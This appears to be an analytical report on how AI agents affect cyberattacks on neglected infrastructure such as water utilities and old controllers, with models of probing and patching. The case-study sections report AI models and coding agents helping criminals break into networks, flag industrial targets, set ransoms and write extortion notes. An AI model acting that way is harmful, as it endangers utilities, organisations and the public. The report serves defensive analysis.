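Agents could lead attackers to exploit more old flaws by making the difficult or unprofitable ones worth trying. There are so many unexploited flaws that a small change in the share exploited would be noticeable. If there were 100,000 of them and cheaper attacks made 1% worthwhile, that would add 1,000 newly exploited flaws, more than VulnCheck recorded in all of 2025.

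There is no sign in the figures so far that attackers have begun to work through the backlog of old flaws. In VulnCheck's data, old flaws fell from 36% of the total in 2025 to 30% in the first half of 2026. Their number was nearly steady, at 148 in six months compared with 320 in the previous twelve, and it should have risen if attackers had started on the backlog by June.

The catalogues could easily miss such a change in neglected infrastructure, though. They include a flaw only if someone notices and reports an attack, and few people watch old controllers closely enough to notice one. Only 13 of the 884 flaws in 2025 were in industrial systems, compared with 191 in network equipment and 163 in website management software. Intrusions that use a factory password, or send commands to a controller that accepts them from anyone, may not be catalogued at all. The evidence is better for small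 organisations' websites. Website management software accounted for a third of all newly exploited flaws in early 2026, a larger share than VulnCheck had seen before.

### What patience adds

Besides published flaws, attackers can exploit brief mistakes that no public register lists, such as when the technician bypassed the gateway.

Suppose a mistake leaves a system open for *w* days and an attacker returns every *T* days. If the mistake is equally likely to begin at any point between visits, the chance that the attacker sees it is

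*w*/*T*

as long as *T* is greater than *w*, and 100% otherwise. An opening of seven days has about a 2% chance of being seen by a yearly visitor and a 23% chance of being seen by a monthly one. A weekly visitor is certain to see it.

The difference grows if the owner keeps making mistakes. If mistakes create one seven-day opening a year for ten years, at unrelated times, a yearly visitor has about an 18% chance of seeing at least one, and a monthly visitor has a 93% chance.

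If a flaw is never fixed, probing more often only lets attackers find it sooner. An attacker who scans once a year finds it after six months on average, and one who scans weekly finds it after three and a half days. Frequent probing is therefore most useful against owners who do fix their mistakes, because infrequent scans can miss a flaw that is open only briefly. A well-run utility with an occasional lapse could lose more of its protection to persistent probing than one that has left the same modem open since 2015.

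If each system has one seven-day opening a year, an attacker needs about 52 visits to catch each opening, whether by visiting one system weekly or 52 systems once a year. At $2 a visit, the price of an agent's run in the website tests, each opening costs about $104 to catch. If each visit takes $1,000 of a skilled person's time, the cost is about $52,000. Visiting a system more than once a week catches no more of these openings, but it gives the attacker more attempts at each.

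Extra attempts help if the agent often fails to recognise or use an opening. If each visit has a 30% chance of success, seven daily visits could raise the chance of at least one success to as much as 92%. The increase may be smaller because repeated failures often share a cause.

This assumes that the attacker already has the system on a list and that nobody blocks the visits. Anyone can find systems to list by consulting existing scans, and many neglected systems don't block visits. But a utility that limits who can connect to its gateway may prevent the attacker from reaching it.

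### How much of the change is due to AI?

Most of the fall in Mandiant's mean happened before AI agents could do serious hacking. The mean fell by 70 days between 2018 and 2025, and 58 days of that drop had occurred by 2023. According to AISI, no model could complete its expert-level hacking tasks before April 2025. AI might have contributed to the remaining 12-day drop, but Kutscher writes that Mandiant does not consider 2025 the year in which breaches were the direct result of AI.

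Verizon's latest figures are also too early to settle the question. They cover attacks from November 2024 to October 2025, which Help Net Security's *Verizon DBIR* (2026) notes was before the surge in AI-assisted searches for flaws. Verizon attributed slower patching mainly to the growing number of flaws. According to CGTN (2026), it judged that attackers were mainly using AI to automate familiar techniques, but said this assessment might already be out of date.

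In its half-year report, the most recent of these studies, VulnCheck identified 1,061 flaws that people had found with AI's help and confirmed attacks on 14 of them, or 1.3%. The ratio for flaws in general is 1.4%, so flaws found with AI do not seem unusually dangerous. But the comparison provides little evidence about attackers who use AI, because they can use an agent to exploit a flaw that a person found in 2015.

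More disclosures can also look like more attacks. VulnCheck saw a large increase in exploited flaws published from 2024 onwards, which it links to companies registering many more flaws in website add-ons. Attackers may have been using similar flaws before then, but unregistered flaws weren't counted.

One change in VulnCheck's figures does look like what AI would produce. An agent that can quickly turn a published description into a working attack should increase the number of flaws exploited soon after publication. VulnCheck recorded 80 flaws first exploited between 1 and 31 days after publication in all of 2025, and 75 in the first half of 2026 alone, so the rate nearly doubled. The new decoys could account for some of this, since they ran for only the last few months of 2025 and recorded attacks on 61 of the 495 flaws in the 2026 report. But the share of flaws exploited by the end of the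 first month, including those attacked on or before publication, hardly changed.

None of these studies separates the effect of AI from the effects of more disclosures and better detection. A study could start by using only sensors that ran throughout the period and measuring the share of published flaws that were attacked. It could then compare simple flaws with complicated ones and those in rarely used products. Attackers could already exploit simple flaws quickly without AI, so if AI is responsible, the second group should show the larger change. Better detection would probably affect both groups.

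The figures also stop in June 2026, less than three months after Anthropic announced Mythos Preview. Attackers had had little time by then to use models of that class, and investigators had had even less time to find the attacks.

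## What have attackers done with AI so far?

Attackers have used AI to break into networks in dozens of countries, set ransom demands and prepare attacks on industrial controllers. In the best-documented cases, one person or a small group worked at a scale that would normally require a larger team, but they often failed against well-defended systems. The largest known wave of attacks on neglected infrastructure, against US water systems in July 2026, may not have involved AI.

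### Six hundred firewalls

Between 11 January and 18 February 2026, a Russian-speaking attacker broke into more than 600 firewalls, the devices that control which traffic enters a network, in over 55 countries. AWS's *AI-augmented threat actor accesses FortiGate devices at scale* (2026) describes the campaign. Amazon's security researchers think the attacker was one person or a small group, had low to medium skill, and was probably after money. They know of no link to a state.

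The firewalls' log-in pages were open to the internet, with weak passwords and no multi-factor authentication. AWS saw no sign that the attacker exploited a flaw in the firewalls' software. The attacker used commercial AI models from at least two companies to write software, plan attacks and choose the next steps inside victims' networks. AWS judged that this much custom software would normally suggest a well-funded development team, although much of it was crude and failed in unusual conditions.

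The attacker took complete databases of log-in details from several organisations and then targeted their backups, which extortionists often try to destroy before they lock a victim's files. AWS does not report any locked files or ransom payments, so we don't know whether the campaign made money.

This is the closest real match to what Herley's model predicts when attempts become cheap. The attacker took whatever was easy to reach rather than selecting victims by industry. The attacker's notes record repeated failures against systems that owners had patched or closed off, and describe one victim's main systems as well protected. After such failures the attacker moved on to easier targets, which makes sense when the next attempt costs very little.

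Six hundred firewalls in 39 days is about 15 a day. A person working eight hours every day would have had half an hour for each, including the time lost on failures. But software could guess passwords in bulk long before AI agents existed, so the 600 break-ins may be due more to weak passwords than to AI. AI probably mattered more after the break-ins. Each firewall held a description of a different organisation's network, and someone had to study it to decide what to attack next. That work used to limit how many break-ins a small group could follow up.

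The number of victims is also uncertain. Some of the firewalls had neighbouring addresses, which suggests that they belonged to one large organisation or to a company that runs networks for its customers. There may therefore be fewer victims than firewalls, or more if a service company's firewalls gave access to its customers' networks.

This campaign does not support two parts of the prediction. The attacker moved on from targets instead of returning to probe them again, and AI did not make the attacker very adaptable. The models' instructions were technically accurate, but the attacker struggled when a network differed from the plan. The models dated from early 2026 or before, and newer agents might have coped better.

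### One extortionist and 17 organisations

Anthropic's *Threat Intelligence Report* (2025) describes a criminal who used the company's coding agent to steal organisations' data and threaten to publish it. The operation may have affected at least 17 organisations within a month, including government bodies, healthcare providers, emergency services and religious institutions.

The agent did more of the work than the models did in the firewall campaign. According to Anthropic, it looked for vulnerable systems, operated inside victims' networks, and made some of the decisions about how to get in and what to take. It analysed the stolen financial records to set each ransom, and wrote the ransom notes. Most demands were between $75,000 and $500,000, and a few were higher.

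This case is an early example of the tailored extortion that Carlini and colleagues argued AI could make cheaper. If an attempt costs $10, one $75,000 payment covers 7,500 attempts. But Anthropic does not report that anyone paid, so the demands show only what the criminal hoped to get, as do the advertised prices of stolen bank accounts.

The threats relied on private records such as salaries, patient details and lists of donors, so the case provides little evidence about extortion through industrial equipment.

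Anthropic is the only source for all this. The company named no victims and published simulated examples instead of the criminal's own material. It could see what the criminal asked the agent to do, which outside investigators usually can't, so its account of AI's role is probably reliable. It could see less of what happened to the victims, which may be why it wrote "potentially". Anthropic benefits from showing that it catches misuse, though this case also reflects poorly on its safeguards.

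### A water utility in Monterrey

In January 2026, an unidentified attacker broke into a water and drainage utility in Monterrey, Mexico. According to SecurityWeek's *Claude AI Guided Hackers Toward OT Assets During Water Utility Intrusion*, the break-in was part of a campaign against several Mexican government organisations. Dragos' *AI in the Breach* reports that another security company, Gambit Security, recovered a large amount of material from the campaign and asked Dragos to examine the part about the utility.

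The attacker used models from Anthropic and OpenAI to study the utility's office network, write software and move between computers, according to WaterWorld's *Cyberattackers used AI to map pathways into water utility OT systems*. While exploring the network, Anthropic's Claude identified a system connected to the industrial equipment as a valuable target. VPNCentral's *Hackers used Claude AI to identify OT systems* reports that attempts to log in to that system failed, and that Dragos found no evidence that the attacker had reached the industrial equipment. The attacker then went back to stealing data.

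For neglected infrastructure, this case may be more informative than the two larger ones. Many intruders in an office network would not recognise an industrial system or know what to do with it, but the model pointed this one out to the attacker. The utility lost that protection, but its log-in still kept the attacker out. A pump station that still used its factory password would not have had that second protection.

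According to Fixed Intel, Dragos similarly warned that AI makes industrial equipment more visible to attackers who are not looking for it. But Dragos also said that attackers could not, at the time, use AI agents to carry out industrial attacks autonomously.

### Agents in late 2026

By November, investigators were describing attacks in which AI did nearly everything. Google concluded that Russian-speaking hackers had run the first fully automated AI cyberattack (Otto, 2026). *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (Google Threat Intelligence Group, 2026) describes it as part of a wider shift among attackers from asking a model for help to deploying groups of agents.

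Google found that these tools trade stealth for speed and leave obvious traces. In *Recent Trends and Tactics of Agentic AI Attacks*, Dekel and Fakterman (2026) also found distinctive traces in campaigns they tracked for the security company Palo Alto Networks. The agents in those campaigns used standard hacking tools. These traces do little to hinder an attacker at a utility where nobody is watching for them.

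Speed can matter even when someone monitors a system, because staff who check their alerts every morning could easily be hours too late. The Hacker News' *Microsoft Details AI-Assisted ISP Attack That Compromised Three Peer Servers* (2026) reports an intrusion at an internet provider in which the attacker gained access to subscriber records and compromised three servers within 13 minutes.

*AI agents scale and speed up Chinese-linked attacks* (Zorz, 2026) reports that the security companies CrowdStrike and Kaspersky found links to China among some of the groups using AI. In October, The Hacker News (2026) described a campaign against targets in Japan that used 44 AI agents. If states are behind such groups, agents could ease the shortage of skilled operators that used to keep them from attacking minor targets. The reports are less independent than they look, because the campaign against Japanese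 targets, the internet provider's case and some of the Chinese-linked attacks all involved the same AI attack platform.

Attackers have also used AI to steal money directly. India's cyber agency warned of AI-assisted attacks that abused companies' normal business processes to trigger unauthorised payments, according to The Hacker News' *AI-Assisted Cyberattacks Trigger Unauthorized Payments at Indian Banks and Fintech Firms* (2026). The victim's systems send the money, so the thief doesn't have to persuade anyone to pay a ransom. The thief may still need mules to keep the money out of reach if the bank tries to reverse the payment.

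Most of these accounts come from companies that sell security or AI, but Switzerland provides a rare official count. The Hacker News' *Switzerland Confirms AI-Assisted Cyberattacks Breached Critical Infrastructure Operators* (2026) reports that the country confirmed its first five cases of attackers using AI agents. Four of the attacks succeeded, including two against critical infrastructure. The true success rate could be far lower than four in five, because victims often don't notice or report failed attacks.

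Switzerland also has a baseline to compare these attacks with, because operators of critical infrastructure have had to report cyberattacks within 24 hours since April 2025. The Swiss national cyber security centre (NCSC) received 180 reports from April to June 2025, 145 in the second half of that year, and 200 in the first half of 2026. The monthly average therefore fell from about 60 to 24, then rose to 33.

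If both AI-agent attacks on critical infrastructure had happened in a half-year with 200 reports, they would have made up 1% of the total. The baseline is too short for us to conclude much about the trend. Operators were presumably still learning what they had to report, and the figures stop in June.

### The attacks on US water systems

In April 2026, the FBI, CISA and other US agencies warned that a group linked to Iran was attacking exposed industrial controllers. Their warning, *Iranian-Affiliated Cyber Actors Exploit Programmable Logic Controllers Across US Critical Infrastructure* (2026), lists local governments, water systems and energy companies among the targets. The intruders tampered with the controllers' files and the information on operators' screens, and in a few cases they disrupted operations and caused financial losses. The agencies thought the group's aim was disruption,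 so it did not need to make money from its access.

EPA (2026) confirmed that some of the disruption was at drinking water and wastewater systems. On 22 July, the agencies updated the warning to add controllers from other makers.

A larger wave of attacks on water systems began a few days later. Attackers hit more than 30 community water systems in Minnesota on 26 and 27 July, according to the security company LevelBlue. By 30 July, the FBI and EPA knew of incidents in at least seven states. CBS News' *At least 12 states report cyberattacks on water systems* later gave a higher figure, based on unnamed sources.

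CISA's July figure counted "internet-exposed systems", as quoted in Food Manufacturing's *Water System PLCs Flooded by Cyber Attacks*. Some headlines reported it as 100 utilities, but the number of utilities may be lower.

The worst reported effect was in Clayton County, Georgia, where water pressure dropped and officials advised about 300,000 customers to boil their water, according to the security company Cyware. Minnesota reported no boil-water notices and no effect on water quality, although many systems there were attacked. LevelBlue reports that all nine affected systems in Michigan kept operating safely. Other utilities told the FBI about flooding. Low pressure is dangerous because untreated groundwater can seep into the pipes, but officials found no evidence that drinking water had become unsafe, according to the Center for Infrastructure Security in the Era of AI's *Hackers Target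 Water Systems in at Least Seven States*.

The FBI and EPA explain that the effects depended partly on what the controller did. If a utility loses a controller that only reports the level in a tank, it can send someone to look. Losing one that runs a pump is more serious, unless staff can run the pump by hand.

The Congressional Research Service's *July 2026 Water System Cyber Incidents* (2026) notes that water systems are mostly not connected to each other, so the damage usually stays within one community. It counts nearly 49,500 community water systems. Small systems make up 81% of these but serve 7% of the people who depend on community systems, which works out to about 570 people per small system. Disrupting 100 small systems would therefore affect about 57,000 people, less than a fifth of the number in Clayton County. Mass attacks on small utilities could be frequent and frightening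 but still harm fewer people than one successful attack on a large utility.

Investigators have not publicly established who carried out the July attacks. A memo to utilities mentioned Iran but gave no direct evidence that Iran was involved in Minnesota (DiMolfetta, 2026, *CISA urges water utilities to take exposed systems down after Minnesota hacks*). LevelBlue considers Iranian involvement a credible hypothesis.

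Neither the FBI and EPA notice nor the CISA alert mentions AI. Both were short warnings about urgent precautions, so the omission isn't strong evidence that the attackers worked without it. But they had little obvious need for it. They changed passwords and disconnected controllers at one utility after another, and Cyware reports no confirmed use of a catalogued software flaw.

### The August advisory

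In August, five US agencies, including the NSA and CISA, issued a separate warning about Siemens controllers, *Defending Against an Active Threat to Siemens S7 Series PLCs* (2026). The agencies reported that attackers were using AI to write attack software from public information about the controllers, and were looking for exposed ones that were out of date or poorly protected. The main targets were in manufacturing, energy, water, chemicals, food and commercial buildings.

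The agencies thought the attackers were studying their targets, testing their software and preparing to disrupt operations. They did not name the attackers or report any disruption.

The August advisory doesn't link its attackers to the July attacks, and nothing in it shows that the July attackers used AI. The two are easy to confuse because both involved exposed controllers and water utilities in the same summer. The update to the April warning also added this same maker to the Iranian-linked group's targets, which makes confusion more likely. The attackers in the August advisory could belong to that group, but the agencies did not say so.

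The agencies wrote that AI dramatically reduces the expertise and time needed to develop attacks on industrial equipment. They gave no figures, but Forescout's controller test makes the claim plausible.

They also called the activity "persistent reconnaissance", which makes it the closest of these cases to persistent probing. They did not report how often the attackers returned to the same system, or whether an AI agent decided what to do each time. The attackers may just have run AI-written software on a schedule, which would be persistent but not very adaptive.

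### Comparison with Aliquippa

Attackers were breaking into water systems before AI agents could help them. An Iranian-affiliated group did so at Aliquippa in 2023. EPA later noted that some attacks by Iranian-linked groups on US water systems had forced staff to run equipment by hand, which was also one of the main effects of the July attacks.

Water utilities' concern about hostile states also predates AI agents. In Fortune (2024), Janet McCabe, then the EPA's deputy administrator, said that China, Russia and Iran were seeking the ability to disable US infrastructure, including water systems.

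The July attacks were much larger than the one at Aliquippa, but AI is not the only possible reason. Contractors' similar set-ups may have let the attackers repeat one simple attack at several utilities. The attackers may also have had a stronger motive to disrupt many utilities. Early in 2026, EPA urged utilities to be more alert because of events in the Middle East.

The July wave is therefore poor evidence that AI has made attacks on neglected infrastructure more common, and better evidence that many of these systems already had so little protection that AI could not make them much easier to attack.

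### Would the attacks have happened without AI?

To measure AI's contribution, we would need to compare the number of systems the attackers broke into, A, with the number the same attackers would have broken into without AI, B. AI's share of the break-ins is then

(A − B)/A

In the firewall campaign, A is about 600. If the attacker could have broken into 500 of those firewalls with ordinary password-guessing software, AI accounts for 17% of the break-ins. If the attacker could have broken into only 60 that way, AI accounts for 90%. AWS thinks the operation would previously have needed a much larger and more skilled team, which implies a low B. This is an expert judgement about the whole operation, not an estimate of how many firewalls the attacker could have broken into without AI.

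Even if AI was responsible for nearly everything this attacker achieved, it might be responsible for much less of the total harm to firewall owners, because a firewall with a weak password on the open internet was likely to attract other attackers sooner or later.

The evidence about skill is stronger than the evidence about the number of attacks. AWS's researchers had the attacker's plans, software and notes, which described failures as well as successes. They could see that the attacker struggled with non-routine technical work but had still collected a large set of custom tools and taken over several organisations' networks. The Monterrey case also rests on recovered material. For the extortion case, we have to rely on Anthropic's summary, and accounts of the later agent attacks come mainly from the companies that investigated them.

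To tell whether AI has increased the scale of attacks, we would need to know whether the total number rose, or whether attackers reached systems they used to ignore. A count of AI-assisted attacks isn't enough, because attackers write software and read documents, and they will probably use AI for this work as other people do. If there were 1,000 attacks a year, the share using AI could rise from zero to 90% without any change in the total.

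There is little sign so far of a large increase in the total number of attacks. Hughes and colleagues found that AI had barely changed established criminal businesses, and Swiss critical infrastructure operators reported fewer attacks per month in early 2026 than in spring 2025. The evidence for both mostly predates the AI agents of late 2026.

### Attacks that nobody sees

We know about the firewall campaign because the attacker left the plans and victims' data unencrypted on a publicly accessible server. Anthropic knew about the extortion because the criminal used its service. A careful attacker who runs an open-weight model on private machines would avoid both kinds of discovery. The known cases therefore probably overrepresent careless attackers, who may also be less skilled than average.

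This makes the attackers' failures less reassuring. The attacker AWS described gave up when defences were good, but a more competent one with the same models might have got through and left no notes for anyone to find.

Failed attacks are also missing from the evidence, which makes AI look more effective than it is. If agents tried 10,000 systems and got into five, we might hear only about the five. Security companies have a commercial reason to publicise successful attacks, and journalists are more likely to write about them.

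Neglected infrastructure is especially hard to assess because an intruder can remain there without anyone noticing. In July, operators knew something was wrong because they were locked out of their own controllers. An attacker preparing for a future crisis, like those the August advisory describes, would have good reason to leave the passwords unchanged and keep the pumps running.

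## What changes when defenders automate too?

Defenders can use the same AI models as attackers, and AI companies sometimes give defenders the strongest ones first. Automation helps defenders most where a vendor can fix a flaw for all users at once. It helps much less where people find flaws faster than anyone repairs them, as is normal in neglected infrastructure.

Researchers treat this as a question about the offence-defence balance, meaning how much attackers must spend to succeed compared with what defenders must spend to stop them. In ground wars, the usual rule of thumb is that an invader needs three times as many troops as the defender. *The Impact of AI on the Cyber Offense-Defense Balance* (Lohn, 2025) found no consensus on which side has the advantage in hacking after decades of debate, though many people believe attackers do. Estimates of what an offensive operation costs differ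 by a factor of up to a million, so spending figures do not settle the question.

Lohn collected nine arguments that hacking favours attackers and nine that it favours defenders, considered how AI might change each, and concluded that the field has too many parts for a single answer. That conclusion is persuasive for the internet as a whole, but a narrower question, such as what happens to a small town's pump station, may still have a single answer.

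### The case for defence

An owner can test a system before any attacker does, and should be able to do it more cheaply. The owner can read the settings and the maker has the source code, while an outsider usually has to infer both from the system's responses. In website tests by Wiz Research and Irregular, agents did worse when they had to choose where to look, which is a choice an owner can make for them.

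In CSO's *Cybersecurity in the Age of Instant Software* (2026), Schneier points out that a defender who patches a flaw denies it to attackers forever. If a maker spends $10,000 finding and fixing a flaw in a product with a million users, for example, the work costs one cent per user, and every attacker who relied on the flaw has to look for another.

Google (2026) described a success of this kind to a US House committee in June. Criminals had used an AI model to help find a zero-day and turn it into a working attack, which they planned to use on a large scale. Google worked with the maker to release a patch before they could. It was the only zero-day Google had confirmed attackers developing with AI, though the company suspected states were doing the same.

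AI may also make it affordable to repair old code. Makers have little reason to assign programmers to products they no longer sell, but an agent might read the old program, write a patch and test it on a simulated copy. Murphy and Stone cite a proposal to have AI rewrite old programs in languages that rule out common memory errors. Schneier on Security's *Autonomous AI Hacking and the Future of Cybersecurity*, which Schneier wrote with Heather Adkins and Gadi Evron, describes a future in which customers use agents to patch products themselves instead of waiting for the maker. That would matter most for end-of-life devices, whose makers no longer issue patches. It would also raise the question of who is liable if a customer's patch stops a pump. The essay describes all of this as speculation.

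Some researchers expect automation to help defenders even without patches. *Deception and Detection*, published in the journal *International Security*, argues that defence has more to gain from automation than attack does, because attacking requires creative deception. Someone who changes the password on an unwatched pump has nobody to deceive, so the argument applies better to a spy who has to stay hidden inside a ministry for months.

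The National Academies think continuous AI-driven defence could eventually give owners a structural advantage, because it works better when defenders can see more of their own systems. Attackers would struggle to see as much. But owners lose this advantage when they neglect their systems. For example, a utility may not know about a modem at its pump station that a stranger can find in public scan results.

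### The case for offence

Attackers can tolerate more failure than defenders can. A cheap attack can be profitable even if it fails 999 times in a thousand. But if an automated defender installed patches correctly 999 times in a thousand, and all 53,000 community water systems in the United States used it once, it would break something at about 53 of them. The think tank CNAS (2025) argues more generally that unreliable AI favours attackers who are more willing to take risks and can better tolerate failures and collateral damage. The AI in Forescout's test permanently disabled one of the researchers' controllers. If a utility's defensive agent made the same mistake, the utility could lose a pump.

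Attackers can also quickly check whether an attack worked. *Why AI Learned to Attack Before It Learned to Defend* (2026), from the analyst firm Futurum, argues that this is why AI has helped attackers first. AI models improve fastest at tasks where a computer can check the result automatically, such as whether an attack gained access. There is no equally quick test of whether a network is safe, or whether a patched controller will still work in extreme cold.

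According to the National Academies, AI can readily reduce the steps and time an attacker needs for tasks such as finding flaws. Checking alerts and installing patches are harder to shorten because they involve several teams and can interrupt service. Even if an agent writes a patch in a minute, a water utility still needs someone to install it and an hour when the pump can stop.

Many of Lohn's arguments pair off naturally, and neglect usually weakens the defender's side of the pair:

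| For defence | For offence | At a neglected pump station |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Attackers must get through every defence | Attackers need only one success | There may be only one defence, or none |
| Defenders can observe their networks | Targets are easy to find | The pump is in public scans but not in the utility's records |
| Attacks take time | Attackers choose when to strike | An intruder can take weeks without anyone noticing |
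| Defenders outnumber attackers | Attackers choose whom to strike | Most of the defenders work for someone else |
| Defence can be resilient | Defence has to be reliable | Staff may be able to run the pump by hand, but can rarely stop it to test a patch |

Of Lohn's defensive arguments, resilience holds up best when owners neglect their systems. An old pump with a hand switch still has that switch even if its owner maintains the software badly, and all nine water systems that attackers hit in Michigan in July kept operating safely. Two others, that attacks risk escalation and that attackers have no legitimacy, also hold up because they depend on police and governments rather than the owner.

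CSET, the Georgetown University research centre where Lohn works, argues that defenders could gain more from AI than attackers if AI does defensive tasks reliably and defenders keep up with the faster discovery of flaws. Neglected infrastructure seems unlikely to have anyone who could keep up.

### More effort on both sides

AI lets both attackers and defenders search for flaws much more intensively. In *How does the offense-defense balance scale?*, Garfinkel and Dafoe (2019) modeled what happens when both sides increase their effort together. In their model, the increase helps attackers at first and defenders later.

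One of their illustrations is a country that builds a wall along its border. A wall along half the border does little good because an invader can go around it. Doubling its length closes the gap, which makes the wall much more than twice as useful.

Searching for flaws works in a similar way. When both sides search only a little, they mostly find different flaws, and attackers can use nearly everything they find. As defenders get close to finding every flaw, there is less and less left that only attackers know about. Let N be the number of flaws in a system, and let A and D be the effort of the attackers and the defenders, measured by how many flaws each can expect to find. The number of flaws that only the attackers know about is, on average,

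E[S] = min{N, A} × (N − min{N, D}) / N

If attackers and defenders search independently, the expected number of flaws known only to attackers is the number attackers find multiplied by the share defenders miss. In a system with 100 flaws, that number is 9 if each side finds 10, 25 if each finds 50, 9 again if each finds 90, and zero if each finds all 100.

This shift towards defence happens only if defenders can eventually cover everything and win wherever both sides cover the same point. Garfinkel and Dafoe doubt that the first condition holds for missile attacks on a ship. If each interceptor misses one time in ten, a ship with ten interceptors lets through one of ten missiles on average, and a ship with a hundred lets through ten of a hundred, so extra effort on both sides keeps helping the attacker.

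Neglected infrastructure does not meet the second condition. Garfinkel and Dafoe treat a flaw as harmless once both sides have found it, which is reasonable if the defender then removes it. But a utility that learns of a flaw in a controller is still exposed if no patch exists. Murphy and Stone raise the related objection that the result means little for organisations that barely invest in defence.

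### Finding flaws without fixing them

A toy model shows how much repair matters. Suppose that a system has 100 flaws, that attackers and defenders each independently find a share *a* of them, and that defenders fix a share *f* of the flaws they find. The number that attackers have found and can still use is

100 · *a* · (1 − *f*·*a*)

If defenders fix everything they find, *f* is 1 and the results match Garfinkel and Dafoe's. With less repair they look very different:

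| Share of found flaws that defenders fix | Each side finds 10% | Each side finds 50% | Each side finds 90% | Each side finds all |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 100% | 9 | 25 | 9 | 0 |
| 80% | 9.2 | 30 | 25.2 | 20 |
| 50% | 9.5 | 37.5 | 49.5 | 50 |
| 20% | 9.8 | 45 | 73.8 | 80 |

The share fixed makes almost no difference while both sides find little, but a very large one once they find most of the flaws. Setting the derivative to zero shows that the number of usable flaws stops rising when

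*a* = 1 / (2*f*)

If defenders fix every flaw they find, the trend turns in their favour once each side finds half of all flaws. If they fix 80% of the flaws they find, it turns once each side finds 62.5%. If they fix half, it would turn only at 100%, when there are no flaws left to find. The trend therefore never turns in defenders' favour if they fix half or less of what they find.

The reversal may also be too small to undo the harm. If defenders fix 80% of the flaws they find, attackers have 9.2 usable flaws out of 100 when each side finds a tenth of them, and 20 when each side finds them all. Defenders who start at a tenth can end up better off only if they fix more than about 91% of what they find (1 divided by 1.1).

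Fixing even half the flaws in US water equipment would probably be hard. If 42% of them have no fix, as Udinmwen's figure indicates, owners would have to install 86% of the available patches to reach half.

In this model, defenders can gain more by spending on repairs than on finding more flaws. Suppose that there are 100 flaws, attackers find 90% of them, and defenders find 50% and fix a fifth of those. Attackers then have 81 usable flaws. If defenders use AI to find 90% as well but still fix only a fifth of what they find, attackers have 73.8. If defenders instead keep finding 50% but fix four-fifths of those, attackers have 54.

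Defenders can also protect equipment without patching it. Schneier on Security's *What Anthropic’s Mythos Means for the Future of Cybersecurity* (2026) recommends putting industrial control systems and other hard-to-patch equipment behind a restrictive, constantly updated firewall. One well-run firewall could block access to most of the 100 flaws at once, including those no defender has found. But a badly run firewall gives attackers another way in, as happened with 600 firewalls in early 2026.

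### What the toy model leaves out

Attackers and defenders who use similar AI models may find the same flaws. Garfinkel and Dafoe expect such overlap to favour defenders, and think automated tools may produce more of it than human searchers do. The benefit again depends on how many flaws defenders fix. With complete overlap, the number of usable flaws is 100 · *a* · (1 − *f*). If each side finds half the flaws and defenders fix all of the flaws they find, overlap cuts the number from 25 to 0. If defenders fix only a fifth of the flaws they find, it cuts the number from 45 to 40.

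The model also keeps the number of flaws at 100, while real software keeps acquiring new ones. Schneier wrote in April that AI-written programs were generally full of flaws, though he expected AI to get better at writing secure code. This problem affects old controllers less because nobody changes their software, but people still make new mistakes when connecting them.

A published fix can reveal the flaw to attackers, which is especially worrying for neglected systems. Schneier on Security mentions a research team that showed in September 2025 that it could quickly reproduce hundreds of flaws from public information. Suppose a system has 100 flaws, attackers and defenders each independently find half of them, vendors publish patches for everything defenders find, and the owner installs only a fifth of those patches. Attackers can then use the 25 flaws that only they found and the 40 with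 published patches that the owner didn't install. That makes 65, compared with 50 if defenders had found nothing. Defenders' searches can therefore make a neglected system less safe, even though they protect everyone who installs the patches.

This is a worst case, because attackers have so far exploited only a small share of published flaws. But cheap agents may raise that share.

The toy model also leaves out time. *Defensive Sufficiency in a Stackelberg Model of AI Security* (2026) treats discovery as a race between attacker and defender, each of whom takes a random time to find a flaw. In this race, an attacker may not bother with a flaw that the defender will probably find first or repair soon after a break-in, so fast defenders can discourage some attacks. However, the paper assumes that every defender has some ability to find and repair problems without extra investment, which is doubtful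 for a pump that nobody monitors.

A simpler race shows why slow repair becomes more costly as searching gets faster. Suppose that each side takes *m* days on average to find a particular flaw, with the same chance of finding it on any given day, and that the defender then needs *s* days to repair it. The chance that the repair is finished before the attacker finds the flaw is

½ · e^(−*s*/*m*)

If attacker and defender each need 100 days on average to find a flaw, and the repair takes two weeks, the defender has a 43% chance of finishing the repair before the attacker finds the flaw. If AI cuts the average search to 10 days for both sides and the repair still takes two weeks, that chance falls to 12%, even though the two sides are still equally good at searching.

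### What the flaw-finding programmes have achieved

AI programmes were finding flaws in large numbers by mid-2025. That summer, according to Schneier on Security, one AI company reported more than 1,000 within a few months, and seven teams in a US government contest found 54 in four hours of computing. Google's AI found dozens in freely available software.

In April 2026 Anthropic launched Project Glasswing, which gives selected organisations access to Mythos Preview so they can find and fix flaws before attackers have a similar model. *Project Glasswing* (2026), a blog post that quotes the launch statement, puts the number of partner companies at eleven. Anthropic said that Mythos Preview had already found thousands of serious flaws.

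Schneier on Security's *On Anthropic's Mythos Preview and Project Glasswing* calls the launch "very much a PR play" and criticizes reporters for repeating the company's talking points. But the flaws seem to be real, since Epoch AI recorded a sharp rise in published flaws that spring, even if part of the rise came from more searching.

Repair has been slower. According to Futurum figures that appear to describe Glasswing, a typical serious flaw took about two weeks to patch, and makers had patched only 75 of 530 reported flaws (14%). Both figures could be right if makers had received most of the reports very recently, in which case the share patched may have risen quickly since. They could also both be right if the two-week figure covers only flaws that had already been patched, which were probably the easier ones. In that case, the share could stay low for a long time.

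OpenAI runs a similar programme called Daybreak. In August it split the programme into one part for defensive work, such as reviewing code and checking patches, and another for authorised research into flaws and how to exploit them. According to Futurum, one of OpenAI's models found more than 400 flaws in the core software of operating systems, each of which would let an intruder who already had access to a system gain more control over it.

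PulseAugur's *AI shifts software security economics from discovery to defense* summarises a study that used data from Mythos Preview and the Firefox browser. It suggests that the main bottleneck will move from finding flaws to checking reports, writing patches and releasing them, especially for freely available software whose maintainers cannot keep up with the reports. Industrial controllers often contain such software, and a flaw in it is fixed only after the maintainer writes a patch, the controller's maker adopts it, and the utility installs it. If each of them deals with 70% of the flaws that reach them, only 34% get fixed, well below the half that the toy model requires.

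None of these counts covers what happens after a maker releases a patch. The closest evidence is Censys's study of four business products, which found that the oldest versions' share of installations barely changed between January 2024 and May 2026. Glasswing had been running for only two months by then, but if owners ignored two years of earlier patches, they will probably ignore the new ones too. Much of the searching has also focused on operating systems, browsers and other popular software. A controller that its maker has abandoned can benefit only if it shares some of that code.

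For well-maintained software, the advantage may already have begun to shift to defenders. Mythos Preview found only one minor flaw in the heavily audited code library that Epoch AI described. This is only one library, but the result matches what Garfinkel and Dafoe's model predicts once defenders have found nearly all the flaws.

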